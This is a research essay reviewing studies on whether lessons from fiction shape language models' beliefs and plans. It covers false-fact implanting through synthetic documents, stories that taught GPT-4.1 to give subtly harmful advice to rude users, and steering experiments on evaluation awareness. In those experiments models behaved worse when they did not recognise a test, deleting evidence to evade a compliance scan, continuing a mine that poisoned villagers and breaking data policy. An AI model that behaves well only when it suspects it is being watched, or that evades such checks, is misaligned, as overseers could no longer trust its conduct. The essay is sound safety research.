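### A realistic frame may work like a role

A request for a thriller about finding a car gives a model an explicit story. The prompt "You are a veteran investigator, so give me a realistic plan" gives it a role, and even without the role, a model asked for a realistic plan is expected to present its steps as real advice. If roles change what a model represents as true more than stories do, a realistic frame could have an unwelcome side effect. After recommending television's "enhance" step as an expert, a model may represent the step as sound, which it might not do after writing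 the same step into a thriller.

This conclusion about feasibility is an inference from findings about truth, and none of these studies measured whether a plan would work. Lepori and colleagues' modal difference vectors, which come from isolated sentences, might stay stable in a role where truth directions do not. One short request is also a much weaker influence than a long conversation about chakras, and Darwin's false beliefs hardly moved even after training. The risk is probably greatest late in a long planning session, when the model has already defended its plan several times. A user who wants to know whether the "enhance" step works would do better to ask in a new conversation, without the investigator or the plan.

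## Whether lessons learned from stories keep their fiction label

A model keeps what it learns in training, whereas a role it plays ends with the conversation. Much of what it has read about cracking safes, restarting hearts or breaking into computers may come from novels and film scripts. It can recognise that a text is a novel, much as it can call Hogwarts fictional in the completion test, and still learn from it that hackers guess passwords within a minute.

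Novels and all other training texts adjust the same weights, the numbers that determine what a language model writes. A model could still confine a lesson to stories by predicting that lucky guesses succeed only in texts that look like thrillers. But this improves its predictions only if its training data also includes texts in which such guesses fail. Without those texts, predicting that lucky guesses succeed everywhere would be just as accurate.

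### Documents that announce they are false

The most direct evidence comes from training models on fake non-fiction that carries a warning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they used the fake-document training described earlier, with about 40,000 documents set in an invented world where the claim was true and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered as though the claim were true.

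Some of the implanted claims were egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, or false accounts of recent events. Without warnings, most claims affected more than direct answers. In one test of the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write software for a smart oven. In practical tasks like this, the models mostly acted on the claims, except for the egregious ones.

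The researchers then added warnings to the training documents. The shorter warning stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the invented world and identified the false parts. In another experiment, they trained the model on conversations instead of documents. A system prompt listed the false claims, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers removed this prompt before testing.

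| Added to the training text | Form of the text | Effect on egregious claims | Effect on more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Documents | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Documents | Weaker belief | Little or none |
| Short warning | Conversations | Weaker belief | None |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | No belief | Weaker belief on one demanding test |
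| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | No belief | No belief |

In the demanding test, the model read full descriptions of the true and false worlds and chose the likelier one.

When the researchers asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised the documents as false. Training on the documents still changed their answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training the models may not use their ability to recognise false documents, or may register that a document is false and absorb its content anyway. The experiment measured only what the models believed afterwards, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

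They suggest that training with the instruction to pretend changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful behaviour. That would fit the earlier finding that models trained to speak as Darwin barely shifted on the aether. A simpler possibility is that the model had little to store in its weights because it could get the right training answers from the false claims in the system prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false claims but had little effect on the plausible ones. The form of the text mattered too, since the instruction to pretend worked completely only in conversations.

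Film tricks probably resemble the subtle claims more than the egregious ones, because screenwriters want the audience to find them believable. "Software can sharpen a blurred image" sounds much more reasonable than a new law of gravity. If novels work like these documents, a label such as "a novel" would protect a model least from the tricks that sound most workable.

But there are good reasons to doubt that novels have the same effect. The documents repeated one claim, while a thriller usually shows a trick only once. Models typically believed the claim only after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The warnings were also attached to text that otherwise read as factual, whereas a novel has signs of fiction throughout. And the claims came at the end of training, so no later training could correct them.

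### Whether a trace of the label survives

A model might still internally represent a claim as false even while acting on it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training probes to distinguish true claims from false ones across many subjects. The probes identified most of the implanted false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were all about events. They did detect the subtle technical claims, which are closer to film tricks.

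When the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down one such probe, they found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. A model may therefore represent an implanted falsehood a little like a "what if". But the fake documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that. Even if the resemblance to hypotheticals is real, the larger model still acted on implanted falsehoods.

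Sutradhar and Roger used a different method on models trained on fake documents without warnings. They translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared when a model processed a false claim it had not been trained on, but they were about as rare for the false claim it had been trained on as for true facts. Applying this method while a model trains on documents with warnings would help decide between the two explanations for why the warnings fail.

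A model may also learn to discount unreliable sources in general. The forum essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that language models can recognise fabricated documents and should be expected to learn from them differently. Slocum and colleagues found little sign of this. It made no difference whether their documents cited famous institutions, believable invented ones or none at all. However, all the documents in a training run supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one, as it often would if trained on both thrillers and police manuals.

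### What stories about people passed on

*Story Imprinting* (2026) used actual stories, although they were short and had little plot. Each had two human characters, one of whom asked the other for help. In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, the person asking for help became rude, and the helper gave advice that sounded friendly but was subtly harmful. In the rest, both characters stayed polite and the advice was good. Every training example began with a user asking for a story, so the text was explicitly presented as fiction.

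The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The harmful stories, which made up fewer than 2% of the total, had therefore changed how the model treated real users.

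Models also picked up characters' preferences from stories, even when no character stated them. In another set of stories, the helper always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but descriptions of the helper's body language implied that they liked or disliked the work. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 stories of one kind, then asked it to choose between spreadsheet work and giving emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which the helper liked them and 16% after stories in which the helper disliked them, compared with 43% after neutral stories. Its preference for logic puzzles, which appeared in none of the stories, shifted in the same direction.

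The models copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly adopted the dismissive character's habit instead. The models had therefore learned which kind of character had which habit, but they also showed these habits outside stories.

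This seems to conflict with the finding that an instruction to pretend prevents belief. One difference is that the system prompt in that experiment spelled out the false claims, while the request for a story never mentioned the trait. Perhaps a pretend or fictional frame is better at keeping a lesson from carrying over to other contexts when it specifies the content it applies to. A novel's cover is more like the request for a story, because it labels the book as fiction without listing which procedures the author made up.

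*Story Imprinting* measures traits and preferences, not beliefs about how the world works. The closest it comes is a test of moral priorities, but a view about whom to help is still very different from a belief about whether software can recover a number plate. In that test, some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today, and objects such as sweatshirts linked each character to a university. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers 54.8% of the time when the characters from elite universities favoured future generations, compared with 21.1% when those characters favoured people alive today.

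A useful follow-up experiment would give the helpful character a technique that doesn't work in reality instead of a bad temper. If the technique then appeared in the assistant's plans, competent experts in fiction would be a particular concern because they resemble the assistant. The effect might be smaller in ordinary training, where stories are mixed with much other text. Such mixing made habits transfer much less in a version of the experiment that used a model without assistant training.

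### Models trained with and without novels

Another approach is to leave novels out of the training data. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They trained one on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

On Wikipedia articles that neither version had seen, the version trained without novels predicted 65% of hidden words correctly and the version trained with novels 63%. The version with novels may have done slightly worse because it was trained on less Wikipedia text. Even so, it was consistently better at predicting a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you" and "her", words for mental states such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities such as "could" and "would". On unseen novels, it predicted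 66% of hidden words correctly, against 54% for the other version.

Roland and So also had each version generate 50 sentences. About half of those from the version with novels included dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. The version without novels wrote sentences like those in an encyclopaedia or a database of pop songs and sports results. The novels gave the model examples of people who talk, want things and respond to one another. Planners need some of this too, because they have to anticipate what a shopkeeper or a guard will do. But Roland and So tested word prediction, which can't show whether the novels also taught BERT false ideas about how things work. Better prediction of the word "could" also doesn't show that the model represents what could happen.

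There is a hint that training on fiction can do some harm to larger models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Norwegian model extra training on different kinds of text. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve its results, while adding only fiction seemed to make them worse. The overall score covered 28 tasks, including translation, grammar and summarising as well as questions about common misconceptions, so a lower score is not evidence of false beliefs. The fiction collection also had fewer than half as many words as the non-fiction books, so the model probably trained on the same text more times.

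### Myths that models mostly reject

Tests of whether models believe popular misconceptions date back at least to TruthfulQA (2021), but the models it first tested are long obsolete. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four newer models on 50 false statements about psychology. Several are familiar from films, such as the claims that lie detectors are accurate, hypnosis recovers lost memories, and people with amnesia forget everything about their earlier lives.

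Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B 22% and GPT-4o 24%. In earlier results, people accepted 51% and 63%. This suggests that models don't simply absorb whatever films and popular belief repeat. Koopman and Zuccon propose that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they did not test this.

The choice of myths probably helped the models. All 50 come from a book that debunks them, and psychologists have since used the list in other studies. A false belief gets onto such a list only after someone has noticed it and written a correction, so the low rates are weak evidence about mistakes in stories that no expert has corrected. Koopman and Zuccon also did not trace any of the myths to films.

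In another experiment, closer to planning, they had a model write a short passage defending each myth and then asked about the myth again with that passage in the prompt. Llama 3.3 now accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%. Part of the rise may come from following instructions, since the prompt asked the models to answer using the passage. Still, a film trick early in a plan could affect later steps in a similar way.

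Newer models can recall some details of films, but not most. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) gave Gemini Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 only a film's title and year and asked questions about it. Each model answered about 40% correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. A model that recalls the plot of a heist film may also correctly predict that the heist would fail in real life, so these scores do not measure misconceptions.

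A direct test would use mistakes that many films share, including some that non-fiction rarely discusses. For each mistake, researchers would question the model about it openly and also set a task that depends on it, as with the smart oven and baking temperatures. For the blurred number plate, they would ask whether software can recover the characters. They might also ask for a training checklist for officers who handle camera footage and see whether "enhance" appears on it.

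### Where non-fiction corrects the stories

Models also read non-fiction, which may correct what they learn from stories. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) offers some support for this from medicine. The study asked general-purpose assistants about the evidence for unsupported medical claims. The assistants denied the claims in 85% of responses and supported them in 10%. The study also searched training collections for documents on such claims. In two models, Alpaca and OLMo, support for a claim was more closely related to the share of documents that endorsed it than to their number. A large number of bad documents may therefore do limited harm if there are enough good ones. However, this is only a correlation, and the search was not limited to fiction.

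If what a model learns about a claim depends on the share of documents that support it, non-fiction corrects a story only when it addresses the same claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 thrillers show "enhance" working on blurry footage and 100 articles explain why it fails, so 90% of the documents support it. Adding 1,000 police manuals that recommend looking for other cameras, but never mention enhancement, leaves the share at 90%. The manuals don't teach the model that the film version fails, though they do give it a better plan to imitate.

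Trade publications and fan wikis make fun of the famous "enhance" trick, so it should be well corrected. Correction should also be good for first aid, common crimes and everyday computing, where many people write about what works and mistakes soon become obvious. Correction is likely to be limited where people who know the facts have reasons not to publish them. Banks do not describe how thieves nearly got into their vaults, and security teams keep many of their procedures private. Failures may also go unrecorded because nobody learns from a burglary abandoned at the planning stage.

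Factual accounts can also leave out small practical details. A historian of a coup may explain why the army changed sides but not how long it took to find someone who could operate the radio transmitter, while a novelist can make up an answer in a sentence. Events that have never happened, such as an AI system taking control of a country, have no records at all. Analysts can point out errors in stories about these events, but they can't report how the plans worked in practice.

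On such subjects, asking for a realistic plan may help less than the genre formula suggests. The 30% floor in the worked example was the rate of fiction-derived mechanics in human-written non-fiction. If a model carries lessons from novels into its own non-fiction, its floor could be higher than 30%.

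## What happens when a model is steered from fictional to real

A realistic frame changes only the prompt, and the model still has to infer that the situation is real. Steering could act on that inference more directly, by suppressing whatever in the model's activations marks a scene as fictional. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried this on several of them to find out whether they behaved well in safety tests partly because they recognised the tests as artificial. It was not trying to improve their plans.

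### Signs of fakery that grew during training

The earliest of these studies appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model. As training went on, the model remarked more often that a safety test looked like a test. Models rarely do anything harmful after making such a remark. The researchers worried that a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and behave well for that reason. Recognising a test, whether or not the model says so, is called evaluation awareness.

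To look for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early version of the assistant with the finished one. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose from the early version to the finished one on various sets of text. On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. On documents like those in the original training text, features barely changed, so the model had not started to treat all writing as more fictional. For one set of tests, the researchers measured only the prompts, before the model wrote anything, so the rise there can't be a by-product of the model's own remarks about being in a test.

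"Fictional" may be the wrong word for much of this. The feature labelled as fictional content and entities reached the top ten in only one of four sets of misconduct tests, where it came seventh. The feature for fake or suspicious content reached the top ten in all four and came first in two. That feature makes words such as "fraud" more likely, and real-world frauds such as forged invoices are fake without being fiction. The other two features that the researchers singled out respond to machine-generated text and to discussions of AI safety. The finished model may have been responding more to signs that a text was artificial or untrustworthy than to signs that it was a story.

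### A direction from one pair of sentences

The researchers chose 14 directions that might help the model recognise a test. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder, and four came from contrasting prompts. For the fictional-versus-real direction, they used a single pair of prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the real prompt's activations from the fictional prompt's. They suppressed this direction by steering the opposite way at every token.

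One pair is very little to build a direction from. Lepori and colleagues averaged 70 pairs for each of their modal difference vectors, so that accidents of wording would mostly cancel out. Here the two sentences differ by one word, so subtracting them removes a lot of irrelevant content but keeps everything the model associates with that word. For example, a story is likely to follow "fictional scenario", perhaps with heightened drama and no consequences for anyone, and the direction could represent any of these things.

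The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that did not make the model incoherent. They left out garbled replies.

### Conduct under steering

The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model is an agent with access to things like email and files, and has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the assistant has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files, without discussing whether it should.

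The table gives results for this test and two others. Misconduct means taking the harmful or dishonest action that the scenario offers.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, no steering | Misconduct, no steering | Misconduct with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
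| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 chosen features made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios, but only some of these suppressions led to misconduct, mostly in 1% to 5% of cases. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misconduct. This is good evidence that random disturbance alone does not explain the effects of suppressing the chosen features.

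The evidence is weaker for the fictional-versus-real direction. The researchers gave all the features the same length, but they left the directions from contrasting sentences at different lengths. Steering with that direction may therefore have disturbed the model more, or less, than steering with any of the features did, so a random feature is not an exact control for it.

Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without it. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and in over 40% of the research scenarios. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and suppressing some directions made it misbehave more than Sonnet 4 in the 100 scenarios. Later training apparently improved the model's conduct in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

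The fictional-versus-real direction had a clearer effect in longer interactions. Anthropic had another AI model act as an auditor, which invented a situation and played the people and computer systems in it over many turns. Across 50 sets of auditor instructions, suppressing either the fictional-versus-real direction or the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well above those of random features. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or with wherever the scenario was leading, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

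In one audit, the model managed a mine and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. Without steering, it said the situation looked like a test and refused to take part. When steered by suppressing the feature for fake content, it kept maximising production as reports of poisoned villagers came in.

### Why the steered model behaved worse

An agent with good values should take more care when the villagers are real, so taking the scene as real explains very little by itself about why the steered model behaved worse. For that explanation to work, recognising a scene as artificial must also have been making the model behave better, and its training could have taught it to do so. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the 100 in the main test. If the model mostly practised refusing temptation in contrived scenes, signs of contrivance could have become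 a cue to refuse, and suppressing them would remove the cue.

Anthropic suspects a milder explanation, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Steering could then remove the reminder without making the model represent the scene as real. One audit doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the model still kept track of the rule but gave it less weight than its score on the task. With the feature for fake content suppressed, it trained a content filter on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was explicitly violating the data policy.

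The directions may also mix several concepts. A direction that was partly "this is artificial" and partly "behave ethically" would produce the same results. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, since the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Its later work suggests such overlaps are fairly common. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for fraud and deception became active in that model when a user only wanted to practise customer-service calls. If pretending and defrauding share a feature, suppressing it could make a model less likely to recognise wrongdoing as well as less likely to treat a scene as pretence.

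A feature can have opposite effects at different strengths. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes steering the model with a feature for unsafe and risky code while it was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced it, because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the forbidden act and disapproval of it. The result for the fictional-versus-real direction could therefore be misleading, because it comes from a single steering strength.

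Finally, steering may have made the model reason less well. The model deleted the company's files without thinking aloud about it, which is unusual even for a misbehaving model that hasn't been steered. The random features are evidence against this explanation for the other features, but weaker evidence against it for the fictional-versus-real direction, because of the difference in length.

If steering makes a model treat its situation as real, it might also make the model weigh whether the steps in its plan would work. If steering only removes an ethical reminder or impairs reasoning, there is no reason to expect better plans. The Sonnet 4.5 results don't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one could be.

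It's also unclear how much these features matter when the model isn't being steered. Anthropic collected ten replies from the early version of the model to each of the 100 scenarios. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly.

### Stories and tests

Most of the scenarios in these studies were both invented and tests, but the two properties are independent:

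| | A test | Not a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | An invented company tempts the model to delete evidence | A user asks for a thriller about a car chase |
| About the actual world | An exam question about a real chemical | An investigator asks how to find a car |

An implausible company name is some evidence that a scenario is a test, which may be why suppressing features for fantasy and imagination made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. But a user who wants a thriller isn't testing the model, and a test can consist entirely of factual questions. Steering a model away from "this is a test" is therefore a different intervention from steering it away from "this is fiction", even if both have similar effects on contrived scenarios. The second is more relevant to plans, because someone who asks how to find a car is probably not running a test, and the risk is that the model suggests a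 method taken from television.

### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers used the same pair of sentences to build a fictional-versus-real direction. Suppressing it and several other directions and features had little effect on the model's behavior this time.

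In the audits, steering the model from fictional to real typically increased misconduct modestly, but steering with random features had similar, weaker effects. Anthropic concluded that some of the increase came from simply disturbing the model. In two of three sets of scenarios where the model worked as an agent, its conduct did not change. In the third, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail, misconduct rose slightly with some directions but not with random features.

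This fits the idea that Sonnet 4.5 had learned to treat contrived scenes as a cue for good behaviour, since Opus 4.5 had no such scenes in training. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the steering directions and some of the tests. Anthropic still judged that evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's.

The effects of the two kinds of direction differed more clearly in the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that suppressing the direction that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation moderately increased misconduct during audits. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Suppressing the fictional-versus-real direction had a much smaller effect. In the scenarios where the model worked as an agent, misconduct stayed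 near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

The control was also better suited to the question. Instead of random features, the researchers used directions from other pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These directions came from the same method as the fictional-versus-real direction but had nothing to do with fiction or ethics. They too had only small effects. So the best-controlled of these experiments gives little reason to think that suppressing "fictional" changes a model's behavior much.

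Using steering to suppress the testing direction in Opus 4.6 almost eliminated open remarks about tests in its replies to the blackmail scenarios. The researchers also checked for unstated recognition of a test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering substantially reduced this recognition, but the oracle still detected a good deal of it. A model that stops mentioning a test may therefore still represent one, and the same could be true of fiction.

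Training did not change these features in the same way across the three models. In Sonnet 4.5, features for fake and fictional content grew. In Opus 4.5, a feature for narrative storytelling was among those that rose most on the same kinds of scenario. This might mean that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories, though Anthropic calls the significance unclear. In Opus 4.6, features related to AIs in science fiction became less active on such scenarios.

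For Mythos Preview, Anthropic then replaced the fictional-versus-real direction with three new ones, about recognising a test, being under observation, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing them in an earlier version of the model made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In Claude Opus 4.7, the next model, suppressing the same three directions reportedly increased deception more than in earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour as modest but worth watching. In Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic still found significant rates of evaluation awareness, some of which the model did not state. These later results are about models recognising tests, so they are weak evidence of what a model does when it treats a text as fiction.

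### Whether steering could make plans more workable

All these experiments measured how models behaved. A scenario about deleting evidence usually includes a workable method, such as a maintenance window with no logging, and tests whether the model will use it. A model that deletes the files therefore has not shown a better grasp of what works than one that refuses.

Two side results come a little closer to feasibility, because they test knowledge of how laboratory procedures work, which is much more like judging a plan than resisting blackmail is. Anthropic tested whether models deliberately underperform on biology questions that look dangerous. It gave Opus 4.5 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures and the steps for cloning DNA, while suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness or refusal. Accuracy did not change significantly, and Anthropic got the same result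 with Opus 4.6. Steering towards "real" therefore did not reveal any hidden practical knowledge in these models.

But the exam questions contained nothing fictional. A model might weigh feasibility normally on an exam and neglect it only when a request resembles a crime drama. If so, suppressing "fictional" would correct nothing in the exam but might still help with the blurred number plate. The unchanged scores are better evidence against the explanation that steering impairs reasoning, at least at the strengths used on these two models.

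The other side result was that with several directions suppressed, Opus 4.5 corrected users who were convinced of impossible scenarios less clearly and forcefully. One would hope for the opposite from a model steered towards the real world. The evidence is weak, because suppressing some directions improved the model's conduct and suppressing random ones sometimes changed the scores by as much. The researchers found no meaningful difference in Opus 4.6 on the same kind of test.

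A proper experiment would use harmless goals, such as finding the car. Steering can make a model refuse less, so with a harmful goal it could produce more finished plans without making any of them better. The researchers would suppress the fictional-versus-real direction, preferably one averaged over many pairs of texts, and compare the effect with that of suppressing unrelated directions of the same length. They would then reduce each plan to its steps and ask experts who don't know which plans came from the steered model whether the steps would work. They should also repeat the test late in a conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the effect of a steering direction can reverse. If "enhance" disappeared from the plans but other unworkable steps remained, the direction would be changing the genre of the plans but not the model's use of feasibility.

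### Reading activations as sentences

Steering shows what happens when a direction changes, but not what the model was representing beforehand. In 2026, Anthropic researchers developed a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

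$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to write informative ones. Nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, as one must with a probe for fiction or truth.

The researchers applied this to a scenario in which Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model decided against blackmailing Kyle and gave no hint that it suspected a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This is more specific than a feature labelled "fake" because it includes the scenario's suspected purpose as well as its artificiality.

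The descriptions also contain made-up claims. A description of a text about Korean historical records might include a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but not claims that attribute suspicions to the model.

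They therefore tested whether the descriptions changed when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of the model's replies and counted a reply as aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 replies were counted as aware, both from conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, more than 5% of replies were counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never openly mentioned a test. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, so they can be used to compare situations but not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

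Some of these evaluations, such as science questions and repairs to real software, contained no fiction, and the descriptions of activations sometimes identified the test by name. In one case from the Mythos Preview system card, an auditor played a credit union customer whose questions about adding a beneficiary hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis resources and treated the customer as a person in distress, while the descriptions of its activations referred to a safety test. Anthropic then removed audits of that model whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of the remaining turns, compared with about 0.3% in internal coding sessions. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the descriptions, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

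Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the prompts in eleven evaluations to sound more like ordinary use, which is the closest any of this work comes to a realistic frame. One exam question about identifying a compound became a casual message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Signs of evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise. Wording alone can apparently change how a model represents its situation. The chemistry stayed the same, though, so the rewriting made a test question look like ordinary use rather than changing a fictional scenario into a real one.

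Researchers could use the same method on plans. While a model writes that an analyst should enhance the blurred frame, they could check whether the descriptions mention crime dramas, a step that will fail, or neither. Recurring references to crime dramas would be fairly credible, because they are a theme. A description of exactly why the step fails would need independent support, because it might come from the describing copy's own knowledge about blurred images.

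## What realistic prompts and executed plans show

Researchers could test how a realistic frame affects plans without looking inside a model. They would send the same request many times, changing only the words that present it as a story or as a real problem. Experts would then judge the steps of each plan, or someone would carry them out. Such experiments are hard to find. The closest ones either change more than the frame or don't measure whether a plan would work, so most of the evidence about plans is indirect.

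### Near misses

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) comes closest. It presented ten scenarios, such as a conflict between people or a shortage of resources, both as requests for a story and as requests for practical advice. It tested whether solutions that don't work through cause and effect would appear in stories, where they might seem appropriate, even if models avoided them when giving advice.

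However, a story and a piece of advice differ in more than their framing. A story needs characters, a setting and an ending, and may cover the solution in a sentence. The measure would probably also miss most film tricks. "Enhance the image" has the form of an ordinary causal step, in which software processes a picture and a license plate becomes legible, but it fails because the processing doesn't have that effect.

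*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with choices that sound real, such as whether to plant a traditional crop or an experimental drought-resistant one with variable results. The paper acknowledges that the added detail changes the decision itself, because a gamble that makes sense with dollars may not make sense with life-saving medicine. The test also records only which option a model picks, and a model can pick one without writing a plan.

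Telling a model that something is real may not convince it. *VirtualCrime* (2026) has models plan crimes in a simulation. In one experiment, the researchers told models that a user was carrying out their plans in the real world, and asked whether this was credible. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes in 41.8% of runs with one version of the claim and 94.5% with another. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models almost never did. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 73.2% of runs when it was told that the plans were real and that it was responsible, up from 4.5% without either claim. A realistic frame can therefore change whether a model answers without making it accept that anything is real. An experiment that scored only finished plans would miss this change in refusals, and might compare easy requests under one frame with a wider range under the other.

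### Forecasts told as stories

One older experiment did change the frame and then compare the results with what happened, although it tested forecasts and not plans. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, took advantage of the fact that the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended in September 2021. In spring 2023, they asked both models about events in 2022. For the Academy Awards, a direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. A story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants sent each prompt 50 times from separate accounts, which gave 100 trials per prompt for each model. These are the results for GPT-4:

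| Award | Correct when asked directly | Correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

The main problem is that GPT-4 often declined to answer the direct question. For Best Actor, it made no prediction in 48% of trials and gave several names in another 26%. In the 26 trials where it gave a single name, it was right 19 times, or 73%, which is much closer to the 97% it achieved in stories. For Best Actress, leaving out the 40% of trials in which it made no prediction raises its direct score from 13% to about 22%, compared with 42% in stories. So declining explains a good part of the difference, but probably not all. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged the model from making predictions, but in a story the presenter has to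 read out a name.

GPT-3.5 also became more decisive in stories, but it often chose the wrong winner for Best Supporting Actor, naming J. K. Simmons in 83% of them instead of Troy Kotsur. GPT-4's perfect score on the same award is surprisingly good for a forecast made without the results of that season's earlier prizes, and a few later articles may have been in its training data. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about lottery numbers and basketball results from 2022, which neither model got right. That makes a large leak unlikely, but a small one about films is still possible.

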